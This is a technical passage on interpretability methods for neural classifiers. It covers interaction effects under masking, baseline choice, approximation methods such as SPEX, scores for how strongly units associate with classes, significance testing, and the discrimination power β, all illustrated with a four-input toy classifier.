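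Other negative effects do come from a negated feature. On the input 111, ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1) has a joint effect of +1 for x1 and x2 together and −1 for all three inputs, because adding x3 to x1 and x2 lowers the activation from 1 to 0. The effect is negative in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking how the activation changes when the feature is added.

The measured effects also depend on the scale of the output. Li and Zhang use the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), which for the four-input classifier is 2P + 2Q − 1 on class 1 inputs. The probability p is 0.27 with everything masked, 0.73 with one clause present and 0.95 with both. If we used p instead of the log-odds, each clause would have an effect of +0.46 and the full set would have an effect of −0.24, even though no unit in the classifier responds to all four inputs together. This four-way effect appears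 only because the probability can't rise much further once one clause is present.

### Expanding a classifier order by order

Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks based classifiers for categorical inputs*, arrive at the same numbers by writing a network as a polynomial. An input that is 0 or 1 equals its own square, so no variable needs a power above one. Any unit or output z then has an exact expansion with a constant, first-order terms, pairwise terms and so on:

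z = W0 + sum of Wi·xi + sum of Wij·xi·xj + …

For a hidden unit with nonlinear function f, bias b and weights wj and wk on two inputs, the coefficient of xj·xk is

f(wj + wk + b) − f(wj + b) − f(wk + b) + f(b)

which is the interaction effect of the pair with a baseline of 0. Zamuner and De Los Rios derive this for smooth functions, but the formula uses only differences and also holds for ReLU. On binary inputs, P is x1·x2, U is x1 + x2, and R is

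x1·x2·x3 + x1·x2·x4 + x1·x3·x4 + x2·x3·x4 − 2·x1·x2·x3·x4

An interaction effect describes one input, while the polynomial covers all 16 patterns. For example, only the first term of R remains on 1110. For continuous inputs, *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves a similar link between masking and the terms of a Taylor expansion.

When a feature has more than two categories, its coefficients are not unique. A position in a protein, for instance, can hold any of 20 amino acids, and the network receives one binary input for each, exactly one of which is on. Adding a constant to all 20 coefficients of a position and subtracting it from W0 leaves the output unchanged for every real protein, so the coefficients have no meaning until someone chooses a convention. Zamuner and De Los Rios require them to average zero over the categories of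 each feature, which moves as much of the output as possible into the lower-order terms. They compute the coefficients starting from an input of all zeros, where no feature has a category, although the network never receives such an input in ordinary use.

One test of the expansion used images of handwritten digits with binary pixels and a network with one hidden layer of 800 units. The network classified 91.4% of test images correctly, compared with 90.8% for the expansion up to pairs of pixels and 72.5% for first-order terms alone. The gap was larger on the training images, where the network reached 94.8% and the expansion up to pairs reached 90.1%. Terms up to pairs therefore account for most of this network's correct decisions, although the expansion's outputs could still be quite different from the network's.

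### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can hide a conjunction. In the four-input example, suppose we mask each input by setting it to its mean, 0.5. P's activation is 0 with both of its inputs masked, 0.5 with one kept and 1 with both kept. The effect of the pair is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, and each input has an effect of 0.5, as for U with the same baseline. P looks as if it only adds its inputs, because a masked input of 0.5 already meets half of the AND's requirement.

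Li and Zhang replaced masked inputs with the mean for tabular data and most of their image datasets, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the shape for 3D point clouds. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference value and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an explanation.

Ren and colleagues call the best baseline an open problem. They learn baseline values that make the sum of the effects' absolute values small. This criterion would work for P. If both of P's inputs have the baseline r, the sum for non-empty sets over the four combinations of x1 and x2 is 1 + 4r, which is smallest at r = 0. But Ren and colleagues usually start from the mean, which is 0.5 here, and allow only small changes, so their search might never reach 0.

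Another option is to average the output over the masked features' possible values. If all patterns are equally likely, P averages 1/4 with both inputs masked, 1/2 with one kept on and 1 with both kept on, so the constant, the two single effects and the pair effect are all 1/4. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, use the same function as an example, with two mutations that matter only together. Measuring effects relative to the unmutated protein gives a single pair effect of 1, while averaging gives four coefficients of 1/4.

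Dupic and colleagues were replying to Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), who argued in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* that analysis relative to one reference turns measurement noise and local quirks into apparent high-order interactions. Dupic and colleagues agree that direct subtraction, which the alternating sum also uses, is very sensitive to noise. But they show that the two descriptions are exactly interchangeable when the coefficients are fitted by least squares. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats both as part of one family of conventions, and the choice among them doesn't change the model's predictions. A baseline that really means "absent" is useful for finding conjunctions because an AND then appears as one term.

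### Inputs unlike the training data

In the four-input example, every masked input is a normal pattern when the baseline is 0. But a photograph with black squares on it is not a normal photograph, and a network may react to the squares themselves. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are masked, even though the tumour is still visible. An interaction effect combines the network's outputs on many masked inputs, so it can reflect the network's reaction to the mask as well as to the features.

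Vision transformers allow inputs to be removed more cleanly because they process an image as a set of patches and can leave some out entirely. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), these models still classified the example images correctly after dropping patches, while the convolutional network ResNet-50 misclassified the masked images. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) likewise blocks a vision-language model's attention to removed patches and words, because black pixels still carry information.

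Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less compute. They leave the network unchanged and train a linear correction of its outputs to make the prediction on a masked input match the one on the original. This improved importance scores for single features in brain scans. They did not test interaction effects, and correcting the class outputs does not change a hidden unit's activation.

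### OR-type interactions

If v is 1 when x1 OR x2 holds and 0 otherwise, the effects on the input 11 are +1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. This is correct, but it takes three terms to describe one OR. Some researchers therefore define a second kind of effect, which swaps the roles of keeping and masking:

I_or(S) = −(sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(all features except T), over all subsets T of S)

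For x1 OR x2, this gives +1 for the pair and 0 for each single feature.

Using both kinds requires splitting the output into an AND part and an OR part, and there are many ways to do so. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, give the example

(x1 AND x2 AND x3) + (x2 AND x3) + (x3 AND x4) + (x4 OR x5)

which one can describe with three AND effects and one OR effect, or with six AND effects. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) prefers the split with the smallest total absolute effect. Chen and colleagues found that this doesn't give a stable answer. They ran the search twice on the same sentence and the same language model, BERT, from different starting values. Of the 100 strongest interactions, only 21% were the same. They instead look for interactions that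 several networks share, which makes the results more consistent but leaves out whatever is particular to one network. Effects of the AND type alone avoid the problem, since the baseline and the output fully determine them.

### Grouping features and reducing the cost

Computing every effect for n features takes 2^n evaluations of the network, so researchers often group pixels or words into a few larger variables. Li and Zhang grouped the 2,500 points in each of their 3D shapes into eight to ten parts, such as the seat and front wheel of a motorbike.

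How we group the inputs affects which conjunctions we can find. If we treat x1 and x2 as one variable and x3 and x4 as another, then on the input 1111 each variable has an effect of +2 on the classifier's output and the two don't interact. We therefore can't detect either AND, because each is within a single group. If we instead group x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, neither variable has an effect alone but together they have an effect of +4, which looks like one conjunction even though the classifier computes two.

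Newer methods estimate the important effects from a sample of masked inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. It assumes that only a few sets of features matter, chooses the masks with an error-correcting code, and decodes the important sets from the outputs. In a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX found the interaction between "never" and "fails", while methods that score single words rated both words as positive.

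SPEX uses a Fourier expansion, whose terms depend on whether the number of masked features in a set is odd or even, instead of estimating AND effects directly. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for AND effects failed in practice because it amplified noise. Large sets are vulnerable to noise because the alternating sum combines many outputs. The effect of ten features combines 1,024 outputs, so if each output has an independent error, the error of the effect is √1024 = 32 times as large. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) deals with this by learning and removing a noise term for each output, limited to 2% of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked outputs.

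*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed only about a tenth as many evaluations as SPEX. It trains decision trees to predict the network's output from the mask, then computes the Fourier terms from the trees. The method works well because large terms for bigger sets usually come with large terms for their subsets. A single AND of three features gives all eight subsets Fourier terms of the same size, 1/8, so a large term for a subset doesn't mean that the subset is also a conjunction. One therefore has to convert the terms to AND effects, using exact formulas, before interpreting them as conjunctions.

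In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compute several kinds of interaction, including AND effects, directly from the trees. Their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ across 54 datasets. It can also estimate and correct the trees' errors, but the correction becomes noisier as the sets get larger, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features.

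The baseline also affects how closely such estimates match exact values. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) compared a different approximation with exact values on small graphs. For pairs, the cosine similarity (1 for a perfect match in direction) was about 0.87 with a mean or zero baseline, but 0.72 with an all-ones baseline. For single features, it was at least 0.976 with all three baselines.

The evaluations of SPEX and ProxySPEX partly measure how well their estimates predict the network's output on random masks. This is a weak test for large conjunctions. If each feature has an even chance of being kept, only one mask in 1,024 keeps every feature of a ten-feature conjunction, so an estimate can miss the conjunction and still score well.

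## Scoring how strongly a unit or conjunction is associated with a class

An interaction effect shows that a unit responds to a combination of features, but not whether the unit is more active on one class than on the others. Measuring that requires labelled examples and a score that compares the unit's activity across classes. The choice of score matters because the same unit can look like a near-perfect detector on one score and almost useless on another.

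### Six scores

| Score | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | class examples on which the unit fires ÷ all examples on which it fires | If the unit fires, how likely is the class? |
| Recall | class examples on which the unit fires ÷ all class examples | On how much of the class does the unit fire? |
| Lift | precision ÷ base rate of the class | How many times more common is the class when the unit fires? |
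| AUC | (pairs where the class example has the higher activation + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one class example and one other example | How well does the activation rank the class above everything else? |
| Mutual information | H(class) − H(class given the activation) | How much does the activation reduce our uncertainty about the class? |
| Class selectivity index | (highest class mean − mean over the other classes) ÷ (sum of the two) | How much more active is the unit, on average, on its top class? |

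All six also apply to a conjunction if we count it as 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not.

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 when the class is certain. In the four-input example, H(class) is 0.99. The class is certain when P fires, but when P doesn't fire, 3 of the 12 remaining patterns are in class 1, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The average over all patterns is ¾ × 0.81 = 0.61, so P's mutual information with the class is 0.38 bits.

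Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, based the selectivity index on measures that neuroscientists use for brain cells. The index is 0 if a unit's mean activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. At 0.5, the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most is three times its mean for the other classes.

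Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" relative to this table, because they treat the unit's firing as the truth and the label as a prediction of it.

### The scores for the four-input example

| Unit | Precision | Recall | Lift | AUC | Mutual information | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (x1 AND x2) | 1 | 0.57 | 2.29 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 1 |
| R (at least three on) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 1 |
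| S (x1 AND x3) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| T (all four on) | 1 | 0.14 | 2.29 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 1 |
| U (x1 OR x2) | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The selectivity index is 1 for both P and T, although T fires on only one of the seven class 1 patterns. Any unit that fires only for one class gets an index of 1, however rarely it fires. Precision and lift have the same weakness, but recall, AUC and mutual information are much lower for T than for P.

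*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives a similar case from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 1,000 test images of each. A unit that responded only to ten cat images would have an index of 1. But only 11% of its 1,000 "most activating" images would be cats, because the other 990 images would be tied at zero activation and about a tenth of those would be cats.

P and U have the same AUC and the same mutual information, even though only P encodes a conjunction. The reason is visible in the share of class 1 at each of U's activation levels:

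| Activation of U | Patterns | In class 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Class 1 is no more likely when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on than when neither is. All of U's information about the class therefore comes from the patterns where both are on, which activate P. If we only record whether U fires, its mutual information with the class falls from 0.38 to 0.04. A table like this is worth making for any unit with a high AUC, since it shows whether the association is gradual or comes only from the strongest activations.

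S is associated with class 1 on every score, although x1 AND x3 is not in the class rule. R has the highest AUC and mutual information, although the classifier gives it no weight. So none of these scores shows what a unit encodes. Experiments that change the unit are needed to test whether high scores predict its importance to the classifier.

Small differences in the formulas can also change the ranking. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) defines AUC without the half credit for ties. Under that definition, P scores 0.57, U scores 0.67 and S scores 0.38, as if S favoured class 0. The half credit matters for ReLU units because they often output zero on most examples, which produces many ties.

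The selectivity index depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to all of P's activations lowers its index from 1 to 0.22 but doesn't change its AUC or mutual information. The index therefore requires non-negative activations. For units with another nonlinearity, Leavitt and Morcos first subtracted each unit's lowest activation.

An AUC far below 0.5 also indicates a strong association, because the unit is then reliably less active on the class. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, therefore replaces the AUC with 1 − AUC when a unit's activations on a concept are mostly negative.

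### Comparing a conjunction with its parts

A conjunction can score well just because one of its features does. To check, we can compare the probability of the class with and without each condition.

| Condition | Patterns | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 0.44 |
| x1 | 8 | 0.625 |
| x1 AND x3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| x1 AND x2 | 4 | 1 |
| x1 AND x2 AND x3 | 2 | 1 |

The simplest test removes one condition at a time and checks whether the probability falls each time. The three-feature conjunction fails because the probability is still 1 without x3. The conjunction x1 AND x2 passes because removing either feature lowers the probability to 0.625. But x1 AND x3 also passes, because its probability of 0.75 is higher than 0.625.

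A stricter test is whether the conjunction predicts the class better than its features do as separate pieces of evidence. The feature x1 is on in 5/7 of class 1 and 3/9 of class 0, so seeing it multiplies the odds of class 1 by 15/7, or about 2.14. The same is true of x2 and x3. If two features were independent within each class, seeing both would multiply the starting odds of 7/9 by 2.14 twice, giving odds of 3.57 and a probability of 0.78. The actual probability for x1 AND x3 is slightly lower, at 0.75, so the combination adds nothing. For x1 AND x2 it is 1, well above the 0.78 expected from the separate features.

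We can also test whether a conjunction or unit adds information about the class beyond the others already found. Once we know whether x1 AND x2 holds and whether x3 AND x4 holds, the class is certain, so S adds no information. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies this kind of conditional test to units, using data with known, randomly generated sequence patterns. When some irrelevant units were correlated with relevant ones, testing each unit separately almost always selected at least one irrelevant unit. The conditional test kept the rate of such errors close to its target.

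The conditional test needs more data when two units carry nearly the same information, because neither adds much to the other. In one experiment with such units, the test reliably found single units only with 2,000 or more examples. It would find neither unit if both were exact copies of P.

Data miners have long searched for conjunctions of this kind without any neural network. In contrast-set mining, the support of a conjunction is the share of a group's examples in which it holds, and the aim is to find conjunctions whose support differs between groups. *Debugging Crashes using Continuous Contrast Set Mining* (2019) describes a standard algorithm, STUCCO, which works in levels:

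1. Test every single feature. Keep those whose difference in support is statistically significant and also larger than a chosen minimum.
2. Combine the features that survive into pairs, and test the pairs in the same way.
3. Continue with larger conjunctions, using a stricter significance threshold at each level because there are more candidates.

For x1 AND x2, the support is 57% in class 1 and 0% in class 0. For x1 AND x3, it is 43% and 11%. The ratio of the two supports, called the growth rate, is infinite for x1 AND x2 and 3.9 for x1 AND x3. It is also infinite for the conjunction of all four inputs, for the same reason that T's selectivity index is 1. Many algorithms therefore also require a minimum support, while others return a fixed number of top-ranked patterns, according to the survey *Contrast Pattern Mining* (2022).

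Subgroup discovery, a closely related field, often handles this with a single score: the share of all examples that meet the condition, multiplied by (precision − base rate). The score is 0.14 for x1 AND x2, 0.08 for x1 AND x3, and 0.04 for all four inputs.

Searching level by level can miss a conjunction whose parts have no association with the class. In XOR, x1 AND NOT x2 guarantees class 1, but the probability of class 1 given x1 alone is 0.5, the same as without it. A search that discards x1 at the first level never reaches the pair. If we already know a unit's formula from its weights or activations, we can avoid this problem by testing the formula directly. These tests concern the labels, whereas discrimination power (β) measures whether a conjunction consistently pushes the network's output towards a class.

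### Many classes

With more than two classes, one can compute precision, recall, lift and AUC for each class against all the others. But these single-class scores understate how informative a unit is when it separates one group of classes from another. For example, with ten equally common classes, a unit might have activation 1 on every example of some classes and 0 on the rest.

| Classes on which the unit fires | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) |
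|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The two scores rank these units in opposite orders. The index measures how close a unit comes to detecting a single class, while mutual information is highest when the unit splits the classes evenly.

Morcos and colleagues found the same disagreement in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Batch normalization, a common training technique that standardises each unit's weighted sums, substantially lowered the units' selectivity index but raised their mutual information. Someone using only one of the scores could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether the units had become more or less informative.

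In *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, Wu, Lin and Tang (2015) trained image classifiers whose units end up either fully on or fully off, and found that some units were consistently on for one set of classes and consistently off for another. A few of these divisions were easy to name, such as animals against artificial objects, but others came from simple visual properties such as square shapes or rugged textures. In the last hidden layer of the classifier with 1,000 classes, 42% of the activations were on. A unit that was on for exactly 420 of the 1,000 classes would have an index of only 0.41, although its mutual information would be 0.98 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for an on-off unit.

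One solution is to score groups of classes as well. Bykov and colleagues added 473 broader categories, such as "truck", to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each unit, they searched for the combination of categories, joined by AND, OR and NOT, with the highest AUC. They tested the method on the output units of three classifiers, where the class each unit represents is known. It identified the correct class for 73–87% of the units, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection.

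### Rare classes and rare firing

Precision depends on how common the class is. S fires on 43% of class 1 examples and 11% of class 0 examples. If it kept these rates but class 1 made up only 0.1% of the examples, its precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.004, while its recall, AUC and selectivity index would not change. Its lift would rise from 1.7 to 3.9, but the highest possible lift would rise from 2.3 to 1,000. Precision and lift are therefore hard to compare between classes of different sizes, or between a balanced test set and ordinary data.

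AUC has the opposite problem, because it can stay high despite a large mismatch when the class is rare. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 1% of images that show a dog, but the label covers only half of the dogs, chosen at random. The AUC is still above 0.99, because the unit is inactive on nearly all the images without the label, while precision falls to 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the version of AUC used here often did not drop when they deleted half of a concept's labels. They attribute most of these failures to concepts or units that are active on few inputs.

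This also explains why a search for the highest AUC tends to find narrow labels. For one unit of the image classifier ResNet18, the best three-part formula that Bykov and colleagues found was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. When they required a formula to cover at least 1%, the best one described public transport and motor vehicles more broadly and had an AUC of 0.82. Both scores are for the same unit, so an AUC means little without the share of examples that the label covers.

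For rare classes, the area under the precision–recall curve is often a better summary. To compute it, one lowers the firing threshold step by step and averages the precision, weighting each step by the recall it adds. In the dog example, this score would fall to about 0.5, as precision would.

The precision of a unit that rarely fires is also hard to estimate reliably. If its true precision is p, the chance that k independent firings all belong to the class is pᵏ. After ten firings, all in the class, we can be 95% confident only that the true precision is above 0.74. After a single firing in the class, the bound is only 0.05.

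### Disagreements in trained image classifiers

Several studies had reported "object detectors" in the hidden layers of image classifiers, while others found hardly any. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, suspected that the disagreement was partly due to the choice of score. They applied several scores to the same 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, a 1,000-class image classifier, using about 720,000 images that it had classified correctly.

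Two of the scores came from earlier studies. One was precision on the 60 images that activate a unit most, with 0.75 as the cutoff for a detector, and the other was the selectivity index. Gale and colleagues added scores from signal detection theory, including informedness. This is recall minus the share of images from other classes that are above the threshold, and they chose the threshold that makes it largest. One unit shows how much the results can differ:

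| Score for one AlexNet unit, class "Monarch butterfly" | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision on the 60 most activating images | 0.98 |
| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Highest informedness | 0.82 |
| Recall at the threshold for the top 60 images | 0.05 |

Of the 60 images, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so the unit easily counts as a detector by the 0.75 cutoff. But 95% of the 1,241 Monarch butterflies in the data fall below the activation threshold for those 60 images, and for 72 of them the unit's activation is zero.

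The two earlier scores also gave conflicting results. In one layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The strictest score was the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class, and its highest value for any unit was 0.08.

The highest informedness of any unit was 0.91, again for Monarch butterflies. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above this unit's threshold did not show Monarch butterflies. Their other figures imply a share of at most about 98%. Either way, false alarms far outnumber butterflies, mainly because only 0.17% of all the images show this butterfly, so even a small rate of false alarms produces a large number of them.

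Gale and colleagues conclude that none of these units should be called an "object detector". They admit that this is partly a matter of terminology, and suggest that a detector should at least respond to most of its class and produce more hits than false alarms, which is a demanding standard when there are 1,000 classes. One unit has an informedness of 0.91 for Monarch butterflies, so they are at least ten times more common among the images above its threshold than among all images. The unit is a poor detector by itself, but a classifier could get a lot of information from it by combining it with other units.

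The results were similar for units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two newer classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Of the three units with the highest IoU for "bus", none reached a precision of 0.75, and one had a precision of 0. This comparison covers only a few units, and some disagreement is to be expected because IoU measures overlap with labelled pixels while the other scores use whole images.

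Gale and colleagues also asked people to look at images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. At least 80% of participants agreed on the object they saw for only 3–4% of units in two hidden layers, compared with 59% of output units. Even when people agreed, the object seldom matched the class that activated the unit most on average. An easily named image is therefore poor evidence that a unit is selective for a class.

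Some hidden units in small networks meet the strictest standard, which is that their activations for one class do not overlap at all with those for the other classes. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, counted such units in networks that sorted 500-bit patterns into ten classes, where the members of a class shared a block of bits. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units met the standard. There were far fewer when the network had one output per class, as most classifiers do, and none when the shared blocks were noisy enough. Perfectly selective units therefore seem to depend on a feature that all members of a class share, and photographs of an object rarely have such a feature.

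### Testing against chance

A unit can get a high score by luck, especially when there are few examples. A permutation test measures how often this would happen. It shuffles the labels among the examples many times, which removes any real link between the activation and the class, and recomputes the score each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as high as the one from the real labels.

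For the four-input example, we can count the shuffles exactly if we treat the 16 patterns as a sample of 16 examples. There are 11,440 ways to choose which seven are in class 1, and in 220 of them all four patterns that activate P are in class 1. P's p-value is therefore 220/11,440 = 0.019. The p-value is 0.005 for R, 0.19 for S, 0.39 for U and 0.44 for T. T's perfect precision and selectivity index are very weak evidence, because a unit that fires once has a 44% chance of firing on class 1.

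AUC is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney statistic, which compares two groups by rank, so the Mann–Whitney test can show whether an AUC differs significantly from chance. Bykov and colleagues use this test to attach a p-value to every label. An ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so under the normal approximation any AUC above about 0.58 is significant at the 5% level. An AUC of 0.58 is a weak association, so a significant result does not mean that the unit separates the class well.

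*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) illustrates the difference between the significance and the size of an association. Of 32 units with confirmed labels, 29 were significantly more active on images of their concept than on other images. But the confirmed unit for "snowy mountain" fired on 95% of snowy mountain images and 53% of other images. A report should therefore give the size of the association together with the p-value.

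Like an IoU score, a p-value should come from examples that were not used to choose the label. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) ensures this by using 80% of the images for each label to confirm that the unit fires on the concept and holding out the other 20% for a Mann–Whitney test. It applies the same procedure to labels that are conjunctions, such as "mountain, bushes".

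### Searching many units and formulas

Even on new data, testing many candidates produces false discoveries. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and if none of them had any real association with the class, about 25,000 would still have p-values below 0.05. There are several ways to correct for this:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%.
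- Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. It gives the same guarantee and never finds less.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank j at which the p-value is at most j × 0.05/m, and accepts everything up to that rank.

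With the six units of the four-input example, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and only R passes. Holm's version gives the same result. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first three ranks are 0.0083, 0.017 and 0.025. P and Q both have a p-value of 0.019, which is below the third limit, so the procedure counts R, P and Q as significant. Its basic guarantee assumes independent tests, as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes, but these units share inputs. With more data, the methods would agree. If each pattern occurred twice in the sample, P's p-value would be 0.0003, well below the Bonferroni limit.

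*Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) prefers Holm's procedure to the Bonferroni correction used in contrast-set mining. It also describes an approach by Geoffrey Webb that reduces the number of tests by searching half of the data for promising conjunctions and testing only those on the other half. If the search reduces 499,500 pairs to 100, the Bonferroni limit rises from 0.0000001 to 0.0005.

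Permutation tests can also correct for the search. After each shuffle, one repeats the whole search and records only the highest score across all units and formulas. A real score is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maximum scores. This accounts for correlation between units, which Bonferroni ignores. *ConceptTracer* (2026) uses such a correction for the mutual information between neurons and concepts. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) also tests whether a neuron's association with a concept stands out from its associations with other concepts, which is a better test of specificity than a comparison with zero.

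Researchers have applied similar methods to sparse autoencoders, which can have thousands of features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses "knockoffs", artificial copies that imitate how the features vary together but have no link to the labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method found 129 features. The target applies to the average over repeated uses, so the share of false discoveries in any one list can be higher.

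None of these corrections shows that training produced the association. In the four-input example, x1 alone raises the probability of class 1 from 0.44 to 0.625, so an untrained unit with a large positive weight on x1 would probably pass a permutation test given enough data. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a position paper by Leavitt and Morcos (2020), makes the related point that a count of selective neurons is informative only if we know how many to expect without the effect in question.

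*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing results with those from an untrained copy of the network, as La Rosa and colleagues did for their formulas. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper gives a similar example, comparing the activations of a randomly initialised language model with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the correlations look significant without a correction for multiple tests. A correction should remove those, but other results on random networks are well above chance because even random weights preserve a lot of information about the input, so the right baseline for such cases is the score on the random network.

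## Testing whether a combination consistently favours one class

Discrimination power, or β, measures whether a combination of features pushes the classifier's score for a class in the same direction on most of the examples where the combination's interaction effect is large. The scores in the previous section instead compare a conjunction with the labels.

Li and Zhang introduced β as one of four tests of whether interaction effects describe something a network has learned. The other three measure how many combinations matter on each example, and whether the same combinations matter on other examples and in other networks.

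### Which combinations matter to a network

Li and Zhang trained 18 networks on six tasks.

| Task | Networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Has player X won this game of tic-tac-toe? | two fully connected networks | 100% |
| Which indoor location do these wifi signal strengths come from? | two fully connected networks | 97.75% |
| Is this handwritten digit a 3? | LeNet, three ResNets, two VGGs | 99.99–100% |
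| Is this person wearing eyeglasses? | AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-13 | 99.5–99.7% |
| Is this a bird or only background? | AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 95.7–96.4% |
| What kind of object is this 3D shape? | PointNet, PointNet++ | 97.4% and 98.6% |

For images and 3D shapes, they labelled eight to ten parts by hand, such as the nose and left eye of a face, and treated each part as one feature. They did this for 100 handwritten threes, 50 faces, 20 birds and 100 motorbikes. The output was the log-odds of the correct class. They counted an effect as salient if its absolute value was more than 5% of the largest effect on the same example.

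Only about 20 to 80 combinations were salient on each example. A face with nine parts has 512 possible combinations, including the empty one, so most had almost no effect. *Learning to Understand* (2024), from a different research group, similarly reports that many real-world functions have few large interaction effects, mostly for small combinations.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that a network has relatively few salient effects if the high-order derivatives of its output are zero and its confidence rises as less of the input is masked but does not fall too far on masked inputs. These conditions are common but not guaranteed.

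To test whether salient combinations transfer between examples, Li and Zhang listed the combinations that were most often salient within a class. A list of 40 to 150 combinations covered 60–80% of the salient ones on an average example. With nine parts, 100 combinations chosen at random would cover only about 20%, so examples of a class share many salient combinations.

They also compared pairs of networks trained for the same task, some with the same design but different initial weights and others with different designs. They measured the share of one network's salient combinations that were also salient in the other. For two VGG-13 networks, this share was 0.61, or 0.95 when they counted only the first network's effects above 30% of the largest. For random sets of combinations of the same size, it was usually below 0.05.

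This random baseline is too easy to beat, because it draws from combinations of every size. Suppose that both networks have 20 salient combinations on a face with nine parts, and that all of them are single parts or pairs. Nine parts give only 45 single parts and pairs, so two networks with nothing else in common would share 44% of their salient combinations by chance. A fairer baseline would draw random combinations of the same sizes as the real ones. The measure also ignores signs, so a combination counts as shared even if it raises the class score in one network and lowers it in the other.

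### How to calculate β

Take all the examples of one class. Let m⁺ be the number on which a combination has a salient positive effect, and m⁻ the number on which it has a salient negative effect. Then

β = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻)

If a combination is salient on 40 of 100 motorbikes, with a positive effect on 36 and a negative effect on four, β is 36/40 = 0.9. A combination that consistently lowers the class score also gets a high β. In PointNet, for example, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the "motorbike" score on all five motorbikes that Li and Zhang show, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it.

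To summarise a whole network, they averaged β over all combinations, weighting each by its frequency α = (m⁺ + m⁻)/m, where m is the number of examples. Since α × β = max(m⁺, m⁻)/m, the weighted average is the share of all salient effects that have the more common sign for their combination. This average was usually above 0.8.

β counts signs and ignores the size of an effect once it is salient. Two effects of +3 and two of −0.2 give a β of 0.5, the lowest possible value, even though the combination raises the class score a lot on average.

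### What β would be by chance

β cannot fall below 0.5, because the more common sign always accounts for at least half of the effects. With few examples, it is usually well above 0.5 even if every sign is random.

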